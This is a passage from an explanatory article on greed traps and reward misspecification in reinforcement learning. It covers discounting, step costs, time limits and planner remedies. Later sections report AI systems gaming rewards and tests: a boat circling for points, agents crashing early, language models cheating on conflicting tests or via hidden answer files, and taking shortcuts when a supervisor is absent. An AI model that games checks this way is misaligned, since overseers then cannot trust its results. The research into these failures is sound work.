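Points that arrive along the way lose less of their value to discounting. In the earlier corridor, the exit is four steps to the left and nine mints lie to the right. At γ = 0.99, a perfect planner eats all nine mints if the win is worth less than about 54 points, and none if it is worth more. At γ = 0.999, that threshold rises to about 504 points. If the win were worth ten million points, as in the formula of the framework's sample agents, γ would have to be above 0.99999995 for the planner to eat the mints first.

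### Step costs and risk

If the agent loses c points at each step, waiting is worth W + C − cT, so the agent should stay only if C exceeds cT. The value of the win cancels because the penalty doesn't depend on it.

The earlier limit on risk also gives a minimum for C. If staying carries a chance p of losing everything, the agent should stay only if C exceeds Wp/(1 − p). The table gives the extra points needed to justify a wait of 50 steps.

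| What makes waiting costly | Win worth 10 | Win worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 6.5 | 653 |
| Discount factor of 0.999 | 0.5 | 51 |
| Cost of 0.1 points per step | 5 | 5 |
| 5 percent chance of losing everything | 0.5 | 53 |

Discounting affects an agent's choices much like a constant risk that the game will end early. If every step carries a 1 percent chance that the game ends with no further reward, the agent survives 50 steps with probability 0.99^50. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 multiplies a reward 50 steps away by the same number. *Reinforcement Learning* treats γ = 1 − 1/T as an expected lifetime of about T steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore acts as if the game will end after about 100 steps on average, even if it lasts 2,000.

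DeceptiZelda shows how much depends on the weight of a loss. Its first level offers a safe win with 2 points or a dangerous one with 10, and Anderson and colleagues count only the dangerous route as rational. But suppose a win is worth W, a loss costs L, and an agent that dies has collected nothing. Leaving aside the two points for each spider it defeats, the dangerous route is better only if the chance of dying is below

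8 / (W + L + 10).

If only points count, the agent should accept any risk below 80 percent. If a win adds 10 to the reward and a loss subtracts 10, the limit is 27 percent. If both values are ten million, the limit falls to about one in 2.5 million. The 2018 standard suits an agent whose objective is mostly points, or one that can get past the spiders reliably. For most agents built for the competition, which ranks wins first, the nearby door was the better choice.

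### Agents that end the episode to stop losing points

A step cost also makes a long failure worse than a short one, so an agent that cannot yet win does best by ending the episode in any way it can. Discounting does not have this effect, because it shrinks the reward for a late success but leaves a failure at zero, however long the failure takes.

Irpan (2018), a machine-learning researcher, recounts a colleague's attempt to train an agent to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Negative rewards were common and positive ones were hard to earn, so the agent learned to walk out at once and finish with zero. Irpan heard the story second-hand and had not seen a video of the behaviour.

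In *Reward Redesign*, the developer 7174andy gives figures for a similar failure in a simulated car. The reward penalised errors in speed and spacing, so it was never positive, and was about −0.5 per step. A full episode of 5,000 steps therefore scored about −2,500, while a collision subtracted 1 point and ended the episode. Crashing at step 100 gave a total roughly 2,400 points higher than completing the episode. When the developer turned off the simulator's own collision avoidance, the agent learned to crash early.

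The developer argues that no fixed collision penalty works reliably, because the size needed depends on episode length and reward scale. Discounting would limit the problem, since at γ = 0.99 an endless run of −0.5 per step is worth only −50, and a collision penalty larger than 50 would outweigh it. The developer instead converted the cost into a reward between 0 and 1, so that crashing loses the agent all the reward it could still earn. A safety layer that had failed under the old reward then worked. This supports the developer's explanation, although the evidence comes from one small personal project.

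Farama's *Rewards*, part of the documentation for the HighwayEnv driving simulations, gives the same reason for forbidding negative rewards in most of its environments. It also justifies rescaling by saying that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, which is true only when the agent cannot affect the episode's length. Adding b to each reward adds b times the number of steps to the return, so a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

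The same constant causes trouble when a program infers rewards from people's preferences between pieces of behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies a method in which the preferences don't determine this constant. The paper explains that if episodes vary in length, an arbitrary choice can decide whether ending the task is desirable.

### Agents that avoid finishing

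Positive step rewards have the opposite effect. In a boat-racing game that Irpan describes, an agent could earn more by repeatedly collecting power-ups than by finishing the race.

Learning programs normally count everything after the end of an episode as zero. Zero is the best available outcome if all other rewards are negative, and the worst if they are all positive. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes this practice as overestimating endings in the first case and underestimating them in the second.

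This bias is easy to miss in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward written by a designer. In one common method, a discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and the agent gets more reward for steps that look like the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues show in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that the formula for converting D into a reward can matter more than the demonstrations.

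Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another agent goes back once from the second state to the first before finishing. With the reward −log(1 − D), the step from the first state to the second earns about 0.30, the step to the goal earns 0.48, and the step back earns nothing. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77. The detour returns 1.06 because the agent collects the 0.30 twice, so an imitator earns more by taking the detour than by copying the expert.

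The reward log D, by contrast, is always negative, so it encourages the agent to end the episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two effects survival bias and termination bias. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but it still causes early endings. At the start of training, the discriminator easily tells the agent's clumsy steps from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to finish early instead of copying the expert.

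To measure the bias alone, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. An agent controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, just by staying upright. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, an agent with the always-positive reward failed completely despite 600 demonstrations.

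They also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that the discriminator can judge whether the expert would have ended it there. With this change, the agent learned the robot-arm task from the same kind of human demonstrations. According to the 2020 paper, the method can still perform poorly when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task.

### When a time limit looks like an ending

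Training programs often cut episodes short to give the agent more varied experience. If the program treats the cut as a real ending, the agent learns that later rewards are unlikely to arrive, and may settle for a smaller, earlier one.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this on a grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move carries a 1-point penalty, and standing still carries none. Each episode starts in a random square and lasts at most three steps. The researchers trained three versions of an agent that uses bootstrapping, which means it learns the value of each action partly from its own estimate of the next state's value.

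| How the agent treats the time limit | What it learns |
|---|---|
| As a real ending, without seeing the time left | Head for the nearest goal, even if it is out of reach |
| As a real ending, with the time left as an input | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stand still |
| As an interruption, by still counting the next state's estimated value | Always head for the goal worth 50 |

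The first agent bootstraps in only two-thirds of its updates for squares that aren't next to a goal. Each extra step of distance therefore multiplies a goal's value by 0.66 instead of the intended 0.99, before the penalty for the move is subtracted. By the researchers' formula, this agent values the larger goal at about 3.6 points from six steps away and the smaller one at 11.5 from two steps away. With correct bootstrapping, the values would be about 42 and 18.

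How to treat a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task. In GVGAI it is, because running out of time usually counts as a loss. A learner therefore needs to know how much time is left to judge when to stop eating and go to the exit. In another of the researchers' tasks, a jump earns 1 point but leads to a state that costs 1 point per step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step, but an agent cannot learn this without knowing how much time is left.

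On Hopper with a limit of 300 steps, an agent that could see the time learned to dive forward just before the end to gain distance. A second agent, which could not see the time and did not discount future rewards, stood still and collected the bonus for staying upright.

### Is the discount factor part of the task?

Researchers disagree about whether discounting describes what a designer wants or only makes learning easier. Discounting is clearly part of the task when delay is a real drawback. A language model ends its own episode by producing an end-of-sequence marker (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026), and every extra token (a word or part of a word) uses computing time. Several training methods therefore penalise long answers.

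Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used discounting to shorten language models' reasoning. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor, γ, for each token of reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average answer from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91 percent. They chose the discount factor that gave the shortest answers without lowering accuracy in training, so the result doesn't show that other values would also preserve accuracy.

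In tests on a smaller model, stronger discounting shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues' theory explains why. Suppose one policy always succeeds, and another succeeds 90 percent of the time but finishes one or two steps sooner, with equal probability. The less accurate policy is optimal whenever the discount factor γ is below about 0.93. Ayoub and colleagues also warn that a model can collapse into stopping early and lose its ability to reason. They prevent this by limiting how fast training changes the model.

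Critics object to discounting where delay has no such cost. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" that keeps endless sums finite, and argues that designers should optimise the true cost, such as time or energy. In one example, a robot at one end of a corridor can reach the goal in five steps that cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or stay where it is for 1 per step for ever. Staying has an infinite true cost, but discounting favours postponing costs, so staying is optimal at any γ below about 0.916 and the robot never reaches the goal.

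*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) starts from seven axioms of rational choice. These allow the discount factor to vary with the state and action, and to exceed 1 for a time, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. A fixed discount factor γ is therefore a special case that needs its own justification.

The practical defence of discounting is that learning tends to be unstable without it. In experiments by Pardo and colleagues, a standard agent often failed badly without discounting (γ = 1). Giving the agent the remaining time as an input helped most in that setting, so at least some of the instability came from not knowing how much time was left.

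*Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) treats the total return as the real goal and the discounted return as a stand-in. It gives an example in which the best discounted policy loops for ever and has the worst possible total, however close γ is to 1. But one of the rewards in the example is γ itself, so changing γ also changes the game. If that reward is fixed at 0.9, the best discounted policy loops at γ = 0.95 but correctly finishes at γ = 0.99.

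### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

One alternative to discounting is to maximise the average reward per step. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, recommend this for tasks that never end. An optimal discounted policy must be at least as good as every other policy in every state, and they argue that such a policy may not exist when an agent can represent only some of the possible policies. Average reward avoids this problem because it gives each policy a single number by which to compare it with others.

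Maximising average reward per step also removes one kind of short-sightedness. Suppose an agent can repeat either a five-step loop that gives 5 points at the end or a ten-step loop that gives 20. The longer loop yields twice as many points per step, but a discounting agent prefers the shorter one at any γ below about 0.80. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example with the same threshold.

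But average reward can make an early exit more attractive. If the corridor game restarts each time the agent leaves, going straight to the exit earns W every 4 steps, while eating all nine mints first earns W + 9 every 22 steps. Leaving at once is better whenever W is more than 2 points, because the agent can use the time it saves to win again. Georgiev and colleagues similarly show that the size of the bonus for reaching a goal can change the best route when the task restarts. If the game doesn't restart, the average over endless time is zero whether the agent eats nine mints or none, so average reward gives no reason to prefer either.

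Blackwell optimality, which the statistician David Blackwell introduced in 1962, does choose between them. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best at every discount factor close enough to 1. With C extra points after T safe steps, staying is optimal once

γ > (W / (W + C))^(1/T).

If waiting 50 steps earns 7 extra points, the threshold discount factor is about 0.989 for a win worth 10 points and 0.99986 for one worth 1,000. The Blackwell-optimal policy therefore stays whenever there are points to gain and waiting carries no risk or step cost. If there is nothing to gain, it leaves at once. Ayoub and colleagues prove more generally that, in tasks that reward only success, such a policy maximises the chance of success and then minimises the length of successful attempts. Step costs and real risks still matter because they are part of the task, not the discount.

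Any task with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the discount factors γ from 0 to 1 divide into a finite number of ranges, each with its own optimal policy. The last range, where the Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal, can be extremely narrow. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites tasks involving chance in which 1/(1 − γ) must be at least on the order of 2^(n/3) for γ to fall in that range, where n is the number of states. With 60 states, that is about a million, or a γ of about 0.999999. An agent that makes the same choice at 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 might therefore still choose differently closer to 1.

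## Is a greed trap a case of reward misspecification?

A greed trap is usually not a case of reward misspecification. In a typical greed trap, the total reward is higher for the longer course of action, but the agent fails to find it. A misspecified reward gives a higher score to something its designer did not want, so an agent can do the wrong thing by maximising it perfectly. Either fault can make an agent take an immediate win, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which one is responsible.

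### How to tell them apart

The test is to work out what each course of action would earn under the reward the agent actually received, including any discount, step cost or time limit. If the designer wanted the agent to stay, there are four cases:

| Which course earns more | What the agent does | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | Leaves | Search or learning has failed |
| Leaving | Leaves | The reward is misspecified |
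| Leaving | Stays | The reward is misspecified, but the agent is too weak to exploit it |
| Staying, although leaving earned more in training | Leaves | Goal misgeneralisation |

The total for staying should assume skilled play, because a beginner may earn more by leaving even when the reward favours staying.

The test builds on a distinction from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grid games from DeepMind. Each game has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. *AI Safety Gridworlds* calls a game a robustness problem if the two are identical and a specification problem if they differ.

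One of the robustness problems is a greed trap. The agent is on its way to a gold coin worth 50 points and can stop to drink a flask of whisky for 5. Drinking raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its later moves are random and it takes much longer to reach the gold, losing 1 point per step. The reward is correctly specified, because an agent that skips the whisky earns more. But Leike and colleagues point out that some algorithms, such as Q-learning, calculate the whisky's value from what the best policy would earn afterwards, even though a drunk agent can't follow that policy.

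In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that fits its training but not the situations it meets later. Suppose an agent trains only on levels where a waiter makes it dangerous to linger, so leaving quickly earns the most. It may learn to head for exits in general, and still do so on a safe level with nine mints. The reward is right on both kinds of level, but "leave" and "leave when it is dangerous to stay" produce the same behaviour on the training levels.

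Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with the platform game CoinRun. They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. More training on the original levels would not have helped, because getting the coin and reaching the end of the level earn the same reward there.

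### Applying the test to the exit

With no discount and no danger, the sample agents' formula favours staying in Wafer Thin Mints, as does the competition's ranking. A planner that used this formula and left early therefore failed at search. The failure could not have been goal misgeneralisation, because a planner is not trained.

Whether the same behaviour points to a misspecified reward depends on what the designer wanted. In the earlier corridor, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a win worth 100 points, the best plan is to walk straight out without collecting any mints. That reward is misspecified if the designer wanted the mints, but nothing has gone wrong if the designer cares only about winning.

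### CoastRunners

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the reverse failure, in which a learning agent gave up a win to collect points. The agent played CoastRunners, a boat race that most people would try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

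The agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, timing its turns to knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Even so, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

The agent's search succeeded here, but the reward was misspecified. The agent put off a win to collect more points, which Anderson and colleagues count as rational in Wafer Thin Mints. The two cases differ in what the experimenters wanted.

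Both failures depend on how much a win is worth compared with points. The planner in the corridor leaves early because the value of a win outweighs all the points it can collect within its lookahead. The boat never finishes because its reward includes nothing for winning. If a normal finish would have earned the average human score, a bonus of just over 20 percent of that score would have made finishing better than circling. But if the agent had time for both, its best strategy would then have been to circle for as long as possible before finishing, which the designers didn't want either.

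DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide the agent, and says they changed the best policy. OpenAI, however, describes them as the game's own score. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude that a designer must judge the reward together with the environment. Points for collecting items along a path can encourage an agent to follow the path, but if the items reappear, the agent can earn more by staying in one place.

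### A boat race in which both courses earn the same

Leike and colleagues built a small version of CoastRunners. Eight squares form a ring around a wall, and four of them have arrows that point clockwise. Entering an arrow square in the direction of its arrow earns 3 points, and every step loses 1. A full lap therefore takes eight steps and earns 4 points, while stepping on and off a single arrow square takes two steps and earns 1.

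Cheating and racing both average half a point per step. From a corner, their rewards arrive in the same order, +2, −1, +2, −1, so their returns are equal under any discount factor. This reward doesn't favour cheating over racing, but it gives an agent that discovers the cheat first no reason to stop. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that agents trained on this reward find the loop by themselves. The researchers had to train on the hidden measure to get boats that raced properly.

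In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a text version of the game. Models of every size settled on the loop. The two largest earned about 22 points per episode while making almost no progress around the track. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure, because the models never tried a full lap.

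The paper's figures suggest that exploration would not have solved the problem, because a model that tried a lap would have gained almost nothing over looping. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger model that completed laps, earned only 24 points. The episodes lasted 50 steps, so neither laps nor loops could earn more than about 25. The paper gives a maximum of about 50, which appears to come from the original game's 100-step episodes.

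### NetHack

NetHack is harder to classify. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon about 50 levels deep and escape with it, which is called ascension. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition that ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median score, then by mean score. No entry came close to ascending. The winner's median score was 5,300, while human runs that ascend average 6.98 million.

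According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring NetHack agents learned to stay in the early levels and kill monsters instead of trying to win. The researchers blame the use of score as a substitute for progress, and discuss the case alongside CoastRunners. But the CoastRunners boat scored more by circling than it could have by finishing, whereas a NetHack agent that could ascend (win the game) would typically score over a thousand times more than the winning entry did. The NetHack agents' main problem was a lack of skill, which makes their case closer to a greed trap.

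The score is still an imperfect guide to winning. An ascension can score as little as 12,200, and the winning entry passed 30,000 without ascending in one in 20 runs with the Valkyrie, an easy character. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which also uses the game's score as the reward, therefore reports a separate measure based on how likely human players are to ascend from a given stage.

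The agents may not have learned to stay near the surface, either. Hambro and colleagues describe the restriction as intentional, and the top three entries were hand-written programs. Some programmers probably chose it to protect weak characters, because entries were ranked by median, which favored those that did better with such characters.

Some agents also ended a run early once they had reached a certain score. The ranking rewarded this, because once a run is above the median, extra points in it can't raise the median, and the time is better used on other runs. Stopping early would have been a mistake for an agent with a real chance of ascending, but none of the agents had one.

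### Is a misleading reward a bad reward?

Dharna and colleagues explain that researchers don't reward ascension alone because it is so rare that an agent would almost never receive the reward and would have nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore use the score both to represent the goal and to help the agent reach it.

People who see reward only as a statement of the goal would find no fault with the reward in Wafer Thin Mints, because the right plan earns the highest total and finding it is the agent's job. But if reward is also meant to guide an agent with limited time and skill, a reward that steers the agent toward a worse plan is badly designed, even if the right plan still scores highest.

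Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Jonathan Sorg and Andrew Barto developed the second view around 2010 in their work on the optimal reward problem. They separate the designer's objective from the reward that the designer gives the agent. The best reward for a particular agent is

R* = the R that maximises E[F(h)].

F is the designer's objective, h is the history that results when this agent pursues reward R, and E is the average over the environments the agent may face. No reward works better than F itself for an agent with unlimited computation, but a different reward may lead a limited agent to behave in ways that score higher on F.

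In the corridor, a planner that looks four steps ahead leaves with no mints under the usual formula. Suppose the designer makes the exit worth nothing until the planner has eaten nine mints, then gives 0.1 points for each step towards the exit and the normal bonus for winning. The same planner now eats all nine mints and follows the points back to the exit. A planner that looks 14 steps ahead doesn't need this change, so the best reward depends on the agent.

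A stronger agent might also exploit the help. In a game of 2,000 steps, a planner that could look ahead to the end would walk towards the exit and back for 0.1 points every two steps, collecting almost 100 points before it left. A reward added to guide a weak agent can therefore become a misspecified goal for a stronger one, though careful reward shaping can prevent this.

Anderson and colleagues also treat reward as guidance when they compare a deceptive reward to an "inadmissible heuristic". In a search algorithm such as A*, a heuristic estimates the cost still to come, and it is admissible if it never overestimates that cost. With an admissible heuristic, A* is certain to find the lowest-cost path if it finishes its search. When the aim is to maximise reward instead, an admissible heuristic must never underestimate the reward still to come.

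The planner's evaluation function resembles a misspecified reward because it undervalues unfinished games. The reward itself is correctly specified, since it gives the exact total for every finished game and ranks those totals correctly.

An admissible estimate would not be enough either. Suppose the planner valued every unfinished game at nine points plus a win, the highest possible result. It would never leave early, but the estimate would not favor eating a mint now over eating it later, or leaving after the ninth over staying. The guarantee for A* also depends on finishing the search, which a GVGAI planner rarely has time to do.

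### What happens as agents become more capable

The difference matters for safety because better optimisation tends to cure a failure of search, while it can make the effects of a misspecified reward worse. The corridor illustrates both:

| Lookahead | Win worth 9 points, no discount | Win worth 100 points, discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | Eats nine mints, with no guide back to the exit | Eats nine mints, with no guide back to the exit |
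| 4 steps | Leaves with 0 | Leaves with 0 |
| 10 steps | Leaves with 5 | Leaves with 0 |
| 14 steps or more | Leaves with 9 | Leaves with 0 |

Under the discounted reward, the only planner that eats any mints is the one that doesn't look far enough ahead to find the exit. A designer who tested only that planner might conclude that the reward was fine.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of this problem in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine misspecified rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic response, blood glucose control and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents of different sizes on each flawed reward and measured their performance on the true reward.

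In five of the nine cases, optimising the flawed reward led to low true reward. In four of those, performance dropped suddenly as the agents grew and switched to a new strategy. In one traffic simulation, the aim was to shorten the average commute, but the agents were rewarded for high average speed. Smaller networks slowed the traffic slightly to let cars merge onto a highway. Larger ones stopped the merging cars altogether, so the more numerous cars on the highway kept moving quickly.

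The other four rewards did not show this pattern. A flawed reward does harm only if maximising it leads away from what the designer wants. In one version of *Riverraid*, the agent earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but the true measure was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more.

The kind of capability also matters. In another version of *Riverraid*, where the penalty for jerky movement was too small, using larger networks did not lower the true reward, but training for longer eventually did.

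Çağatan and Zhao trained language models of different sizes from one family on Island Navigation, where the reward is correct. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step loses 1, and entering the water ends the episode. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which lost them fewer points than wandering about. One training run of the 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal reliably, but the others did not.

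In Absent Supervisor, the reward is misspecified. The designers want the agent to avoid a shortcut every time, but the 30-point penalty for taking it applies only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The best runs at 7 billion parameters scored about 25 points, or 10 by the designers' measure. The 14-billion-parameter model scored about 40, or 25 by the designers' measure.

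The larger model did better on both measures, so greater capability didn't make the outcome worse here, but it didn't make the model any less likely to cheat either. Çağatan and Zhao say that the gap between the measures narrowed, but by these rounded figures it stayed at 15 points. An agent that takes the shortcut whenever the supervisor is absent would have the same gap on average, because it avoids a 30-point penalty in half the episodes.

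Other studies of language models find that larger or stronger ones cheat less. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents public tests to work with and then checked their programs against hidden tests. Nearly all the models did well on the public tests. All of them did worse on the hidden tests, but the stronger models' scores dropped less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that larger models cheated less but still cheated. The lowest rate it reports, 11.9 percent, came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained with an improved reward and clean data.

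More reinforcement learning may make models more likely to exploit flaws in their tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies this by comparing closely related models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites one such pair, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws 0.6 percent of the time and R1-Zero, a sibling with more reinforcement learning, did so 13.9 percent of the time. The survey calls this suggestive evidence from one model family and warns against inferring a general effect of scale from differences between models.

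These results are compatible if capability has two effects. A stronger model better understands its instructions and can more often succeed honestly, while further training on a flawed reward gives it more practice at exploiting the flaws. Pan and colleagues' agents received only a reward, with no instructions, so their results are a better guide to agents trained from scratch than to language models.

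### Does pressure to win make models cheat?

If models cheat because they give winning too much weight, greater pressure to win should make them cheat more. Several 2026 studies test this, but in most of them the quick way to win is to cheat, so they measure reward hacking rather than the kind of greed that Wafer Thin Mints exposes.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in text games, such as a hidden file containing the answer. They made the word-guessing game *Wordle* harder by allowing fewer guesses, and two other puzzles harder by adding disks or shuffling the pieces more. Across most of the games and the five models, cheating increased steadily with difficulty.

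Raising the stakes in the prompt had little effect on cheating. Some prompts promised the model a reward for winning and a punishment for losing, and others threatened to replace it if it lost. Claude and Gemini models cheated less under the greater threats. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it in all five models but did not eliminate it. The models seem to have cheated more when an honest win was harder, but not when the prompt made winning more important. This is weak evidence about what would happen if training put a higher value on winning, because a threat in a prompt may not change how much a model values it.

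Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested more directly how models choose between a small early reward and a larger later one. They gave seven models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between money now and more money later. The answers yield a discount rate k, where a sum A paid after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today.

Without pressure, the models were patient, with median discount rates (k) between 0.0003 and 0.006. In new conversations, telling them they were under pressure raised k by a factor of 2.8. For a model that started at 0.006, a delayed sum would then lose half its value in about 60 days instead of 167.

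When the same sentence followed an earlier set of answers, k rose by a factor of 12.6. A scenario that described repeated failure without using the word "pressure" had little effect. Ozer and Nti conclude that the models were mostly responding to a cue in the conversation and treating the repeated question as a request for a different answer. The choices were also hypothetical, since the models received no money.

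A second experiment tested five models on 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. The instructions told the model to follow the specification, but also said that its code would be accepted only if it passed every test. The two Claude models never cheated in 240 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent.

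Pressure appeared to increase cheating overall, but the effect was not statistically significant after the planned correction for multiple tests. A later breakdown of the three models that cheated suggests this is because the effect depended on the type of pressure. Telling them they had repeatedly failed raised their cheating rate from 68 to 86 percent, while threatening to shut them down barely changed it, at 67 percent.

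*Breaking Bad* (2026) also links cheating to repeated failure. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model describes a task going badly. The pattern was stronger on average before a model cheated, and weakening it cut the cheating rate from 97 to 39 percent in one experiment. The link was less clear in GPT-OSS, where the pattern appeared in failing runs whether or not the model later cheated.

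*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that pressure can make agents break rules even when their objectives and constraints are perfectly specified. The programming tasks can't show whether this is true, because their instructions conflicted. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence that gave the specification priority over any test that contradicted it and told the model to report the conflict, cheating disappeared in all 280 runs, across seven models.

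In 97 percent of the runs in which a model cheated, the conflict was identified in its reasoning, so the models had not simply misunderstood the original tasks. The success of the added sentence therefore points to a fault in how the task was specified. That fault was not the only cause of the cheating, since the two Claude models followed the specification even under the original instructions.

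## What helps agents avoid greed traps, and what does it cost?

The right remedy depends on why the agent takes the immediate win. A planner has to account for wins it could still reach later, while a learning agent needs an incentive to keep practising the longer route after failing at it. If the reward favours the immediate win, neither remedy helps, and the designer has to change the reward or the task. Most of these remedies make agents worse at some games without traps.

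### Crediting a win the planner can still reach

A planner with a short lookahead treats the end of its simulation as the end of the game. One fix is to store the route to the exit once a simulation has found it. The planner can then value an unfinished state as the win it would get by following that route back, provided enough time remains.

In the earlier corridor, the planner that looked four steps ahead left with nothing because it valued four mints in an unfinished game at less than the 0.667 for leaving. With the credit, the four mints are worth 0.815, so the planner stays and eats until the mints run out.

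The agent then has no reason to walk back to the exit, because a win with nine points and an unfinished game with nine points are both worth 1. Subtracting 0.001 for each step between the agent and the exit solves this. Eating a mint adds 0.037, so the deduction is too small to stop the agent from eating mints.

These predictions follow from the formula, not from an experiment. The credit is also wrong if an enemy can block the way back. The planner could simulate the return several times and reduce the credit according to how often the return fails, but the simulations would use up some of its 40 milliseconds.

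### Planning over whole routes

A planner can also choose between destinations instead of single steps. Bontrager and colleagues point out that DeceptiCoins is essentially one decision between two paths, but a step-by-step search has to consider an enormous number of possibilities. They suggest treating the path from one point to another as a single action, as some GVGAI agents already do.

In the corridor, eating every mint and leaving takes 22 steps, and there are about four million sequences of 22 left and right moves. If the planner chooses only between "go to the next mint" and "go to the exit", just ten plans end at the exit. It can simulate all ten in under 100 steps by reusing the parts they share.

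A planner that chooses from a list of routes can't find a plan that the list leaves out. In Flower, the best plan is to wait for the flowers to grow, so a planner that only chooses which flower to visit next will pick them too soon. If a planner commits to a whole route and doesn't check it again at every step, it may also walk into a spider that has moved in the meantime.

### Combining several goals in one agent

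An ensemble runs several algorithms on the same state and picks one of their suggestions. Anderson and colleagues call the algorithms "voices". Each voice has its own evaluation function and returns one action with a value. Most of the team's ensembles take the action with the highest value.

Their best ensemble has two voices, both based on the tree search OLETS. One rewards wins and points, and the other rewards reaching places the agent has rarely or never visited. The voices split the 40 milliseconds equally. In a slower version, each voice gets the full 40 milliseconds, but the agent stands still on every other step. The table shows how often each agent won in 150 runs per game.

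| Game | Plain OLETS | Two-voice ensemble | Slower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SisterSaviour | 0.7% | 39.3% | 33.3% |
| Lemmings (winning requires giving up points) | 0% | 8.0% | 28.7% |
| Missilecommand | 48.7% | 22.0% | 22.7% |
| Chopper | 99.3% | 76.0% | 16.0% |
| Plaqueattack | 96.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| All 28 games | 55.7% | 53.6% | 45.5% |

Only three of the 12 agents in this comparison won SisterSaviour more than once, and all three were ensembles. Plain OLETS won one run, and the other eight agents won none. Those eight included three ensembles, so combining algorithms is not enough by itself. The three successful ensembles each paired an OLETS voice aimed at winning with one other voice aimed at exploring.

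The exploring voice also caused the losses on other games. Anderson reports that the ensemble spent so long exploring Plaqueattack's large levels that it had no time left for the objective.

For his thesis, Anderson tested more agents on 32 games, eight of them deceptive, with 250 runs per game. One control was OLETS with 80 milliseconds per move, to check whether extra time would help as much as a second voice. The last column rescales each agent's average score on DeceptiCoins so that the worst of the 21 agents gets 0 and the best gets 1.

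| Agent | Wins, all games | Wins, deceptive games | DeceptiCoins score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 59.8% | 69.8% | 0.44 |
| OLETS with 80 ms | 60.5% | 68.5% | 0.41 |
| Two-voice ensemble | 59.1% | 78.3% | 0.20 |
| Two-voice ensemble, voices run in parallel | 61.9% | 79.4% | 0.22 |
| YOLOBOT | 74.3% | 66.6% | 1.00 |
| YOLOBOT plus an exploring voice | 57.0% | 71.6% | 0.20 |

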